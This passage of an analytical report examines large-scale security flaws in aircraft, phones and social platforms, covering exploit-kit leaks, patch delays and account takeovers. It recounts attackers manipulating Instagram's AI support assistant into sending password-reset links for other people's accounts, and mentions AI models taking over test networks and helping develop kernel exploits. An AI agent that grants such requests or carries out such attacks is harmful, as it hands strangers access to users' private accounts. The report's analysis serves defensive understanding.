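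Airlines acted quickly because grounded aircraft earn nothing and regulators could keep them grounded. The work was also cheap, with the FAA estimating three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, and a total of $140,250 for the roughly 550 American aircraft that might need it. Regulators have no similar power over drivers who keep postponing an update.

Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reports that, to modify a jet, a mechanic had to carry a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connect it by cable. At least one major airline did not have enough loaders. Airbus did not know in real time which software version each aircraft was running. A smaller group of mostly older jets needed new computers. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December, while easyJet and Wizz Air finished over the weekend without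 cancelling a flight.

Loading software by cable is deliberately slow, to protect against cyberattack. Kaspersky's researchers could have sent modified firmware from one carmaker's servers to all of its connected cars. Nobody can do that to a fleet of A320s if each aircraft needs a person in the cockpit with a cable. Some newer aircraft have less of this protection. Airlines or vendors can send firmware to some of the 787's network components over the wireless link at the airport, according to Dark Reading.

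Three days is still much too optimistic for a security flaw. Airlines went back to an earlier version of the software that had already been in service. A security flaw may well be in every earlier version too, in which case someone has to write and certify new code. Airbus also took 29 days after the accident to issue the alert. For a flaw in safety-critical code, it seems more realistic to expect the repair to take up to a year and its installation a few days.

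Daniels adds that a recent software update may have made the A320 vulnerable to radiation. If so, the accident is also an argument for the slow testing that delays security patches.

### Security rules

Regulators have been trying for years to replace the FAA's case-by-case special conditions with a general rule. In 2018 Congress told the agency to revise its regulations to prevent unauthorised access to flight systems. In 2020 FAA officials told GAO they were aiming for June 2021, but the FAA did not publish its proposal, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), until three years after that date. Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024) explains that the rule would require makers to assess the risk of deliberate electronic interference and plan how to reduce it. On 1 June 2026 the blog Chemical Facility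 Security News (2026) noted that the FAA had still not sent a final rule to the White House for approval and had just issued another set of special conditions.

The delay may matter less than it seems, because the proposal mostly restates what the special conditions already require. In 2026, GAO judged that the two together match good practice. A design rule also does little for the thousands of aircraft already flying. A 2024 law does more for those aircraft by requiring the FAA to set up regular checks of aircraft software for signs of tampering.

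The European Union has moved faster. Its Part-IS rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees, began to apply to aircraft makers in October 2025 and to airlines in February 2026. They require each organisation to run a system for managing information-security risks that could affect flight safety, and to detect and report incidents. UN Regulation 155 places similar requirements on carmakers, and both are open to the objection that a company can have a management system and still leave a flaw unrepaired. But Part-IS also covers maintenance companies, airports and air traffic control, where attackers have had more success.

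### The systems on the ground

In September 2025 an attack on check-in software made by Collins Aerospace disrupted several European airports, where staff had to check passengers in by hand. The attackers delayed flights without needing access to any aircraft. The disruption spread across several countries because their airports used the same supplier's software, much as flaws in one Bluetooth package affected several carmakers.

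A wider disruption happened by accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. An attacker who could tamper with such an update could cause disruption on the same scale and choose when it happened. The failure is also a reason not to install every patch on the day it comes out, because the computers that crashed had accepted the update promptly.

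Ground systems have many such points. *Turbulence Ahead* (2025), by the American cybersecurity policy group CSC 2.0, counts nearly 20,000 airports in the United States and warns that each part of the industry has its own weaknesses. In 2026, GAO listed the weaknesses behind reported aviation incidents. They are familiar from office networks and include missing patches, unsupported operating systems, default passwords and poor separation between office computers and the equipment that runs physical machinery.

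This is the kind of network that AI models took over in AISI's tests. It is also easier for a criminal to make money from. Passengers' card details are valuable, and thieves broke into the Sabre reservation system in 2016 and 2017 to steal card data. An airline with a terminal full of passengers also has a strong reason to pay a ransom.

Air traffic control is the part of the ground network where an attack could do the most harm. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day. GAO found in 2026 that the FAA had fully met three of its seven objectives for protecting its own networks and partly met the other four. It also found that only one of seven responsible offices could show it had monitored its progress. Controllers can hold departures, so losing a control system would probably stop flights from leaving before it endangered those in the air. False data would be worse than no data, because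 controllers might act on it before anyone realised it was wrong.

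## Can phones be broken into in large numbers?

Criminals infected at least 42,000 iPhones in a campaign that came to light in March 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026). Six months earlier, Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* had stated that there had "never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone". Phones have stronger defences than most cars, and their makers can send out a repair within days. But strangers can reach phones far more easily, because every website, advert and message sends a phone data that it has to process. Regulators can ground an airliner until mechanics have changed its software, but nobody can take a phone out of use because its owner keeps postponing an update.

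### The layers of a phone

Each app on a phone runs in its own sandbox, which keeps a game from reading the owner's messages or bank app. The kernel enforces these boundaries, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them. Since 2018 iPhone chips have also signed the addresses that tell a program which instructions to run next, so an attacker who corrupts the program's memory can't easily redirect it. Another mechanism protects the tables that record which program may use which part of memory, and Apple designed it to work even after an attacker has taken control of the kernel.

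Apple and Google also review apps before putting them in their stores. TechNadu's *Q1 2026 Android Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that both stores still listed apps containing SparkCat, a program that steals cryptocurrency. Review can't stop an attack through a web page, because the owner never installs an app.

An attacker who starts from a web page has to get past several barriers in turn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit, a package of exploits with code that picks the right ones for each phone. Coruna has 23 exploits, arranged in five chains, for iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

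| Barrier | Exploits for it in Coruna |
|---|---|
| Browser engine, which displays the page | 5 |
| Signed addresses in the browser | 5 |
| Browser sandbox | 2 |
| Kernel | 6 |
| Protected memory tables | 5 |

Most of these exploits work on only a few versions of iOS, which is why the kit needs so many. Its developers had to keep replacing exploits as Apple fixed old flaws and added new checks. DarkSword, a newer kit, has to exploit six flaws to take over an iPhone running iOS 18.4 to 18.7.

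### An attack that needed nothing from the owner

The best-documented chain of this kind is FORCEDENTRY. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on a Saudi activist's phone that was infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. FORCEDENTRY was a zero-click attack, meaning it worked without the owner opening anything. It arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and worked on fully updated iPhones.

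The NSO iMessage exploit gave the phone's owner no link to be suspicious of. According to Willison, in *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit*, iMessage passed incoming pictures to many different decoders, including one for an old compression format that few people still needed. The attackers used a flaw in that decoder to gain control over the phone's memory, then escaped the sandbox around it. The attack never went through app review. SecurityWeek quotes two researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, who called it "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen".

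Citizen Lab believes that FORCEDENTRY had been in use since at least February 2021. Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September, and until then updating a phone would not have protected it from NSO's customers. The fix did not prevent similar attacks. NSO later used another zero-click chain, BLASTPASS, which also began with a picture attached to an iMessage. In Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025), the researcher who had studied FORCEDENTRY described a sense of déjà vu.

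### Why chains used to be rare

Apple says that chains like these cost millions of dollars, which is a reason to use them sparingly. If a chain cost $3 million, a figure picked only to fit Apple's description, using it on 30 people would cost $100,000 per person, while using it on 42,000 phones would cost about $71 each. But the chain might not survive such wide use, because every infected phone gives researchers another chance to capture the exploit. Citizen Lab needed only one activist's phone to do so. Once Apple has a copy, it can repair the flaw for everyone.

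Governments can afford such prices and have reasons to watch a few people closely, so surveillance companies sell mainly to them. Bug bounty programs compete for the same flaws, but they often pay for one link in an exploit chain at a time, as with Google's $10,000 bounty for a V8 exploit.

The arrangement depends on buyers and sellers keeping their exploits to themselves, and some don't. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026 an American court sentenced a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris to prison for selling zero-day exploits to a Russian broker. iVerify (2026), which sells phone protection, argues that anyone who sells an exploit loses control over where it ends up.

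### From spies to thieves

Coruna's history supports iVerify on this point. The company says it has "some evidence" that the kit began as an American government tool. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks there is a market for second-hand exploits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Apple fixes the newest browser flaw that Coruna uses |
| February 2025 | Google captures part of Coruna, in use by a surveillance company's customer |
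| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group uses it on visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Late 2025 | Criminals operating from China put it on fake finance websites |
| November 2025 | Google first sees DarkSword, in an attack on people in Saudi Arabia |
| March 2026 | Google and iVerify publish their findings on both kits, and a version of DarkSword appears on GitHub, a public code-sharing site |
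| August 2026 | Seven or eight independent groups are using the leaked code |
| November 2026 | Advertisements carry both kits to phones in more than 47 countries |

Three of these entries rely on other sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) gives the history of the second kit before the leak. The count of groups comes from Antipov's *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (2026). Roshan and Stein's *MoldyRoost* (2026) traced more than 480 advertising domains to one criminal operation. The operation's software matched each visitor's version of iOS to one of up to four kits and recorded which advert had led to each stolen wallet.

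Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in Coruna almost two years before criminals obtained Coruna. They were using n-days, flaws that already have a fix, and every phone they infected through that browser flaw had gone without the update all that time. A leak removes the reason NSO had for restraint, because thieves who didn't pay millions for an exploit chain, and who attack only out-of-date phones, lose little if researchers capture a copy.

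It also removes most of the cost. AppleInsider.ru's *Айфоны взламывают прямо через Safari и крадут деньги* reports that someone is selling a kit for breaking into iPhones for $12,888, with partner accounts and commissions. Censys recovered data that one attacker had stolen. Blaze News' *These nasty iPhone exploits want to steal your money* (2026) says the data contained folders for 179 devices and 11 recovery phrases, which are lists of words that give their holder control of a cryptocurrency wallet. If that attacker had bought the kit and reached no other phones, they would have needed to steal an average of about $1,170 per phrase to break even ($12,888 / 11). One victim described by AppleInsider.ru lost more than $16,000 from three wallets after accidentally tapping an advert.

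So by the formula for an attacker's profit, attacking ordinary people's phones is now profitable. iVerify estimates 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer iPhones that it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). At that rate, 107,000 of every 100 million phones would be infected. The estimate could be too high, because people who suspect an infection are more likely to install a scanner. It could also be too low, because people who install scanners probably also install updates, and because some traces of DarkSword vanish when the phone restarts. About three-quarters of the infections iVerify detected came from criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency, and the rest presumably came from spies.

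Telling people to stay away from dubious websites does little to protect them from these attacks, which can also reach them through popular apps and well-known companies' sites. One DarkSword attack began when an Instagram advert loaded while the victim was scrolling. Mint's *WhatsApp to log out iPhone users running outdated iOS versions* (2026) describes a separate attack in November, in which criminals tampered with a script that well-known companies load on their websites. It may have affected the sites of 178 organisations, including CNN and IKEA.

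### What AI has added so far

None of this required AI. People wrote Coruna's 23 exploits, with comments in fluent English, and the mass attacks followed from leaks. The signs of AI in the kits are slight. Google thinks a language model may have written some comments in the program that Coruna's criminal users installed to steal from victims once the exploits had broken into their phones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says DarkSword shows evidence of AI-assisted design, but a law firm's summary is weak evidence. Recorded Future (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, found that AI mostly added to existing methods in the first half of the year.

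There has been one direct test of whether criminals can use AI to keep a phone exploit chain working. After the DarkSword leak, several people tried to extend it to iOS 26, probably with the help of language models. El Balad's *قد لا تشعر بالاختراق.. DarkSword تعود بنسخة أكثر تخفيا لسرقة أسرار آيفون* (2026) reports that iVerify saw these attempts in September 2026 and that they failed. The attackers did make the kit more stable, harder to detect and better at stealing data. This is what one would expect if the attackers' models were good at the ordinary programming around an exploit but could not replace the exploit itself.

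Experts with the best models have got further. In spring 2026 Calif, the company behind the later PHP discovery, showed Apple an exploit that took control of the kernel on a Mac with Apple's newest memory protection switched on. Tsai's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes the team as saying that Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and helped throughout the exploit's development. Bajaj and colleagues' agents had also found flaws in the kernel that Macs share with iPhones. But Calif's attack started from an ordinary user account. On a phone, that would correspond to an attacker who has already broken out of the browser but still has one of the hardest steps to do.

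It is easy to underestimate what a larger supply of flaws would do to a chain. Mythos Preview took control of V8 with 44% of the flaws it was given. Suppose a model did as well at each of five barriers, and the attempts were independent:

| Flaws to try at each barrier | Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 82% | 38% |
| 5 | 94% | 75% |
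| 3, but one barrier gives way only 1% of the time per flaw | 82% at four, 3% at one | 1.4% |

The 44% figure is far too high for a phone, because the model had V8's source code and the patch, and Apple has designed the later barriers to stop an intruder who has passed the earlier ones. The overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A chain nearly always fails with one flaw per barrier and often works with a handful per barrier, unless one barrier is much stronger than the others.

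A shortage of flaws does not limit attacks on phones that nobody has updated, because leaked exploits are plentiful and the hard part is buying adverts and emptying wallets. For an up-to-date iPhone, though, a price in the millions suggests that working exploit chains are scarce. If AI made them cheap, governments that can't afford one today could watch many more people, and criminals would no longer have to wait for a leak. The failures of September are reassuring only while criminals' models are weaker than the one Calif used, and open-weight models are only months behind the best commercial ones.

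Roshan and Stein found a hint that somebody is already trying to break into phones that have the fix for DarkSword. The software they recovered includes a kit for these phones named GhostWave, and it refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3. The exploit was missing, so it may not work or may not exist.

### Making flaws harder to use

Apple's strongest barrier is Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced in September 2025. The chip gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must supply the matching tag to read or write that block. If the tags differ, the chip denies access and the system shuts the program down. This stops the two most common kinds of memory-safety flaw, in which a program writes past the end of a block or keeps using a block after giving it up. The protection is always on and covers the kernel and more than 70 other parts of the system.

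Apple's own attack team spent five years trying to break the protection. They took real chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones and tried to rebuild them for the new phones, replacing blocked steps with other flaws, but could not rebuild any. The test was a good one because it allowed for attackers adapting, but Apple sells the phones, and its own employees ran the test and chose the chains. Apple's published comparison covers six of them. The protection is not absolute, since Calif's Mac exploit worked on a chip that has it, but Calif still regards Apple's devices as harder to break into than most. In terms of the last row of the table, the protection can make a whole chain improbable without stopping every attempt.

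The more serious limit is that, at launch, the protection came only in the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, because older chips lack the hardware. The first people it protects are therefore those who buy new phones, while criminals in 2026 mostly attack people with old phones or old software. Google offered a form of memory tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to people who joined its programme for users at high risk. Apple, which competes with Google, says researchers have bypassed the version on Google's Pixel phones, and it cites published work.

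Google has put more of its effort into avoiding the flaws. At the rate Vander Stoep reported for C and C++, Android's five million lines of Rust would have had about 5,000 memory-safety flaws if written in those languages. Engineers found one in the Rust code. That code is newer, so fewer people have searched it, but that can't account for a factor of 5,000. Unlike a special chip, safer code protects any phone that gets the update. It doesn't fix the existing C and C++ code or prevent logic errors, which can occur in any language.

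### Who gets the patches

Apple makes both the hardware and the software of its phones, so it can send the same fix to all of them on the same day. It also supports old phones for years. In October 2026 it fixed a flaw that attackers had used against chosen targets. The iPhone XS and XR received that fix eight years after they went on sale, Arntz (2026) notes in *Have an older iPhone or iPad?*. In the spring Apple had repaired the flaws behind the kits even in iOS 15 and 16, 9to5Mac reports. Every iPhone that can run iOS 13, the oldest version Coruna attacks, can also run iOS 15, so a fix was available for every iPhone Coruna can attack.

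Many owners had not installed the repair, however. iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were running the versions DarkSword attacks when it became public in March. Android Authority, citing Apple, puts the share at about a quarter of active iPhones and iPads. iHeart's *Millions of iPhone Users Vulnerable After Hacking Tool Posted Online* (2026) reports that nearly one in three were not on iOS 26 six months after its release. Although phones can install updates automatically overnight, many were still on vulnerable versions.

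Apple's policy caused some of the delay. It used to offer security fixes for an old version of iOS only to phones that couldn't run the new one, so anyone who disliked iOS 26 had to install it or go without fixes. After DarkSword, Apple made an exception for iOS 18, according to AppleInsider.ru. That is better, because people who refuse a redesign should still be protected against thieves. Apple has also promised to release patches faster because of AI hacking tools, according to *Telegram Urges IPhone Users To Update IOS Amid Mass Hacking Concerns*.

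Google usually writes the fixes for Android, but dozens of companies make the phones. A chip supplier may have to adapt a fix before the phone maker builds it into its own version of Android and tests it, and a mobile network sometimes tests it again. Phone fixes get through these steps much faster than Volkswagen's Bluetooth fix got through similar ones, but a maker with many cheap models has little to gain from updating those it no longer sells. Google can skip some of these steps by updating some components, such as the browser, through its app store, but it can't update the kernel this way.

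The share of phones that no longer get any fixes depends mostly on two numbers. If sales are steady, and every phone stays in use for longer than its maker supports it:

share without fixes = 1 − (years of support / years in use)

If each phone of a model is used for six years, counting its second owner, but gets security fixes for only three, half of those in use at any time are unprotected. With five years of fixes a sixth are unprotected, and with eight, as on the iPhone XS, none are. These lifetimes are invented, but they show that two more years of support can protect more phones than any improvement in patching speed. Criminals seem to think old Android phones are worth attacking. ThaiCERT's *"ZeroDayRAT" Spyware Targets Android and iOS* (2026) describes spyware sold through Telegram whose sellers advertise that it works on every version from Android 5, released in 2014, to Android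 16.

App makers have started to force phone owners to update, which regulators can't do. On 30 November WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update over the coming weeks, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). It will also log out anyone whose phone shows signs of infection until they update. Like grounding an airliner, this takes away something the owner uses every day until they make the repair. The rule should work well for iPhones, because nearly all of them can get a fix. On Android, it would lock out people whose phone maker has stopped sending updates, and they would have to buy a new phone to comply.

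### What a phone opens

Most people's phones hold the passwords to their other accounts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers using DarkSword could take messages, photos, location history, saved Wi-Fi passwords and the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords. *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026) describes an October version that also accepts commands from the attacker while it runs. The chip that guards a phone's passwords protects them well when a thief steals the locked phone, but much less well against a program that already controls the operating system of a phone its owner has unlocked.

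Phone break-ins do the most damage to two-factor authentication, because the second check is usually a code sent to the owner's phone. An attacker inside the phone has both the password and the code. ZeroDayRAT intercepts these codes, and its buyers only need to persuade someone to install it, so AI is useful to them mainly for writing convincing messages. Banks can look for logins from unfamiliar devices, but that check doesn't catch an intruder using the victim's own phone.

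Employers are exposed as well. All the company phones that iVerify found infected with DarkSword or Coruna belonged to employees at or below managing-director level, so the criminals were not singling out chief executives. Brad Arkin, a former security chief at Salesforce, told Help Net Security that a break-in which starts with stolen phone credentials "would look like normal activity". Such credentials offer a way into the kind of office network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in AISI's test.

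Restarting the phone usually removes the infection, iVerify says, although the same website can infect it again. The passwords have already been stolen, so the owner still has to change them and end every open session. If one of those sessions belongs to a carmaker's app, a thief could use it to unlock and start the car without attacking the car or the maker's servers.

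## Can a flaw hand over a social platform's accounts?

Anyone who can log in as an Instagram user can read that person's messages without breaking into their phone, because Meta, which owns Instagram, keeps the messages on its own servers. Getting into someone else's account is called account takeover, whether the thief uses a software flaw, a stolen password or deception. The biggest platforms have billions of users, so one flaw in how a platform handles logins can expose more people at once than any flaw in a car or an aircraft.

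### What a stolen account is worth

According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, an account hijacker can read private messages, steal personal information, and impersonate the owner to post publicly and scam their contacts. Many websites let people sign in with a Facebook account, so the hijacker may get into those too.

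Some accounts are worth money for their names alone. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers who stole some short Instagram names in 2026 estimated that the names would resell for more than half a million dollars. Other accounts are valuable for their audiences. Isaac and Tan (2026) write that buyers of accounts with millions of followers include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, who use them to spread messages. An attacker can therefore profit from stealing a hundred well-chosen accounts as well as from stealing millions of ordinary ones.

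### Facebook, 2018

Facebook's "View As" feature showed people how their own profile looked to someone else. Rosen (2018), in *Security Update*, traced a breach of the platform to three bugs that met in that feature:

- View As should only have displayed a page, but in one place it let the viewer post a video.
- A video uploader that Facebook introduced in July 2017 created an access token when it should not have. An access token is a digital key that keeps a person logged in without retyping the password.
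- Inside View As, the uploader created the token for the person whose view the user had chosen, not for the user.

Together, the three bugs gave users a working key to someone else's account. A tool that checks one piece of code at a time would probably miss a flaw like this, because it arises only when the pieces interact. Language models should be better at finding such flaws, as they are with other logic errors. That helps Facebook more than an attacker, since outsiders cannot read the code on Facebook's servers.

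Rosen (2018) wrote in *An Update on the Security Issue* that the attackers began with accounts they already controlled. They stole the tokens of those accounts' friends, then of the friends' friends, and so on until they had reached about 400,000 people. They then used some of these people's friend lists to steal the tokens of about 30 million more.

The attackers took names and contact details from 15 million people. From another 14 million they also took information such as religion, recent searches and the last ten places the person had checked in. They took nothing from the remaining million. Private messages mostly stayed private, although the attackers could see the names of recent conversations for the first 400,000 people. The tokens would have allowed more, since the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) found that the attackers could log on as the account holder.

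The flaw had existed for 14 months when Facebook's staff saw an unusual spike in activity on 14 September 2018. They recognised it as an attack on 25 September and closed the flaw within two days. If the attackers stole all the tokens in those 13 days, they took an average of about 2.3 million a day.

Facebook's repair reached everyone at once, and nobody had to install anything. The company reset the tokens of 50 million accounts that it then believed the attackers had affected, and of 40 million more as a precaution. This logged out both the attackers and the accounts' owners.

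The repair was less complete for other companies' apps. Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Login update*, said Facebook had found no sign in its logs that the attackers had entered any app through its login service. Apps built with Facebook's official tools checked each token daily, so the reset protected them automatically. Other developers might not check tokens at all, so Facebook had to build a tool to help them find the users they should log out.

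In December 2024 the Irish commission fined Meta €251 million, less than €9 for each of the 29 million accounts it counted. Of that, €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the system's design and default settings. The decision came more than six years after the breach, so fines like this can do little to speed up repairs, but they may make companies more careful about new features.

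### A worm on MySpace

The Facebook attackers ran scripts to move from friend to friend, but a program that 19-year-old Samy Kamkar had written spread by itself on MySpace in October 2005. MySpace, which then had 32 million members, let people decorate their profiles, and its filters failed to remove the program from his. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, the program ran whenever someone viewed the profile, added Kamkar to the viewer's friends and copied itself into the viewer's own profile, where the next visitor would set it off again.

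Kamkar had gained more than 2,500 friends after 13 hours, and iTnews' *MySpace superworm creator sentenced to probation, community service* puts the eventual total at one million. Going from one to 2,500 takes about 11 doublings, or one every 69 minutes. Reaching a million takes fewer than nine more, so at the same pace the worm would have needed only about ten more hours, and the early total gave little sign of how far it would spread.

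The Samy worm was a prank that collected friends for Samy Kamkar on MySpace and added a line to profiles calling him a hero. A court gave Kamkar three years of probation and 90 days of community service. But the same program could have posted a scam or sent the viewer's private data elsewhere. MySpace could stop the worm by fixing its site, because the worm used only one method of attack. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested devised a new attack for each machine, so no single fix would have stopped it.

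### Twitter, 2020

In July 2020 attackers took over accounts on Twitter (now X) without using any flaw in its code. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes how the attackers phoned employees and tricked them into giving up their login details. Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020), a law firm's summary of the New York financial regulator's findings, adds that the callers claimed to be from the IT department.

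Some of the employees the attackers first deceived had no access to the account management tools. The attackers used those employees' logins to study how Twitter worked, then deceived others who did have access. The deception also got them past Twitter's two-factor protection. They used the tools to target 130 accounts, tweeting from 45, opening the private messages of 36 and downloading the full data of seven.

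That is far fewer than Facebook's 30 million, but the attackers could choose any accounts they wanted. Twitter stopped many accounts from tweeting or changing passwords while it investigated, to keep the scam from spreading. Afterwards it restricted employees' access to the tools, which slowed its customer support. A company can fix a software bug without this kind of drawback, but defences against staff being deceived make legitimate work harder for as long as they are in place.

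### Instagram's support assistant, 2026

In March 2026 Meta gave an AI assistant the power to resolve account problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers found that they could ask the assistant for help with someone else's account and get the means to reset its password.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that when someone requested a password reset, the system sent the link to the email address they gave without checking that it belonged to the account's owner. An attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

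SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* gives the total as 20,225 accounts. This is an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password will have been the rightful owners. Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, report that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that the thieves got into 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication probably protected many of the other 14,000. The hackers told their followers that the trick failed on accounts that used it, and Meta's letter also contradicts the early claims, repeated in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), that it offered no protection.

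Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach began on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. Facebook's staff took a quarter of that time to recognise the attack of 2018. The slower pace of the Instagram breach may explain the delay, since 20,225 accounts in 44 days is about 460 a day, too few to cause a spike on a platform of Instagram's size. Meta also had public warning, as Engadget reports that people had been discussing the flaw on the messaging service Telegram since March.

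Hackers used the stolen accounts to post political messages, including pro-Iran material from the account of a senior US Space Force official and insults aimed at Donald Trump from the Obama White House account, which had been inactive since 2017. Meta confirms that someone hacked the White House account but disputes that they did it this way.

Meta switched the tool off the same day it learned of the problem and cancelled every reset link the faulty process had produced. The Next Web reports that more users lost access to their accounts two days later and that people on Telegram said the trick still worked. These reports are hard to reconcile with Meta's version of events. The users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed then, and the Telegram claims may be unreliable because thieves had an obvious reason to keep advertising the method.

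Meta says the AI agent was not at fault because the bug was in separate code. That is plausible, since the missing check would have been just as dangerous behind an ordinary web form, and a chatbot should not decide whether an email address is genuine. But Meta connected the assistant to that code and gave it authority over accounts, so the distinction matters more to engineers than to the people who lost their accounts. The month the assistant got its new powers, Meta promoted AI support as a way to stop takeovers by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. The thieves changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts, which closely fits that pattern.

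Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. The Twitter case casts doubt on The Next Web's argument that a human agent would have checked who was asking. However, a deceived employee can handle only a few requests an hour, while a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once. A safer design would prevent any support agent, human or AI, from sending a reset link to an address the account has never used.

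Removing AI from support would also hurt people. Meta says its automated agents helped 30% more users in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts last year, and the 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta partly because so many victims could not get help. Every recovery process has to let in owners who have lost their passwords, so thieves will pose as those owners.

| Platform | What failed | Accounts affected | What ended the attack |
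|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace, 2005 | Filters missed a program in a profile | About 1 million | MySpace corrected its site |
| Facebook, 2018 | Three bugs combined | About 30 million | Facebook closed the flaw and reset tokens |
| Twitter, 2020 | Staff gave their logins to callers | 130 | Twitter cut off the attackers and limited staff access |
| Instagram, 2026 | No check on the address for a password reset | Up to 20,225 | Meta switched the tool off |

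### One repair or thousands

All four companies ran their own servers, so each could end the attack for every user with one set of changes. The same arrangement let the Facebook attackers reach 30 million people through one flaw. Mastodon, by contrast, is a free program that anyone can use to run a small social network. The servers exchange posts with each other but are run independently, so no company can update them all.

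Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists two Mastodon flaws among the thousands of open-source flaws the company has reported. OSV's *CVE-2026-46348* (2026) says the first could let an attacker reach private services on the machine that runs the server, and rates it 8.7 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026) describes the second, which let an attacker rearrange another user's digitally signed action so that a server would accept it but process it differently. It has a rating of 5.3, although Claude had rated both flaws high. Neither flaw hands over accounts by itself. A flaw that Claude found in Rocket.Chat, a chat program that organisations can host themselves, was much worse, because it let an outsider skip the login and become an administrator.

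Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6DSMTXZ8 · mastodon* gives the history of the first Mastodon flaw:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Anthropic records the flaw |
| 23 April | Doyensec, an outside security firm, reports it to Mastodon's maintainers |
| 7 May | The maintainers reply |
| 15 May | They release a patch |
| 20 May | The details become public |

The maintainers had a patch ready 22 days after hearing of the flaw, well within the usual 90 days and faster than most projects on Anthropic's list. Checking the finding before reporting it took slightly longer than fixing the flaw. On 15 May, only people who updated that day were protected. Five days later, anyone who still hadn't updated was running a server with a publicly described flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2026-46349* notes that upgrading was the only remedy for the second flaw.

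Mastodon server operators, many of them volunteers, have to update regularly. The same release also repaired an earlier fix that had turned out to be incomplete, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-47389*. That problem affected every 4.2 release on servers with older versions of the Ruby language, but the fixed versions start at 4.3, so some operators had to make a bigger upgrade. Two weeks later, Mastodon published fixes for another flaw, described in Wiz's *CVE-2026-50128*, and operators had to update again.

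Updating a server promptly only partly protects its users. The second Claude flaw was in how a server handles incoming messages, so people on a server that had not been updated could still see actions falsely attributed to a user on an updated server.

A small invented example shows what each arrangement costs. Take a central platform with 10 million accounts, and a network of 1,000 independent servers with 10,000 accounts each. The central platform takes two days to stop an attack. On the network, half the servers update after 3 days, 40% after 30 days and the rest after 200, so the average account is exposed for:

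0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 33.5 days

That is nearly 17 times as long. However, an attacker working at the speed of the Facebook theft would take 4.6 million accounts from the central platform in its two days. To get as many from the network in 30 days, the attacker would have to break into about 15 servers a day. That would exhaust a person working by hand, but it is a modest target for an AI system that already has a working exploit and has to adapt it to each server. This kind of work held attackers back after the PHP flaws. Independent servers have been protected partly by being too small to bother with, and automated attacks that take little effort weaken that protection, as they do for obscure programs.

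### Attacks that need no flaw

People can also do harm on a platform whose software works as designed. Anyone can open an account, write posts and message strangers. Someone who opens a thousand accounts under invented names and has a language model write for all of them breaks the platform's rules, but no patch will stop them, because they don't rely on a software flaw.

Fixing the software ended the attacks on MySpace, Facebook and Instagram, but it would not have been enough at Twitter. Better controls on staff tools would have reduced the damage there, but the attackers could still have deceived someone. A software fix would not end fake accounts either, because the platform has to keep judging who is genuine, and it will mistake some real users for fakes and some fakes for real users.

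The company's incentives also differ, because a platform loses very little by fixing a software flaw, but stopping scams can reduce its revenue when the scammers buy advertising. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters on Meta's internal documents, quote a warning that further improvements in fighting scams will affect revenue in a way that "may be material".

AI probably changes manipulation on social platforms more than it changes software attacks on them. A company that runs its own platform is better placed than any other defender discussed so far, because it has a software maker's usual advantages and its repairs need no action from users. An attacker can't copy Facebook's servers and practise on them privately, as they could with a phone or a Windows program, so the company has a chance to notice every failed attempt. This doesn't guarantee safety, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra helped Shah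 and Curry find a flaw in a carmaker's live login system.

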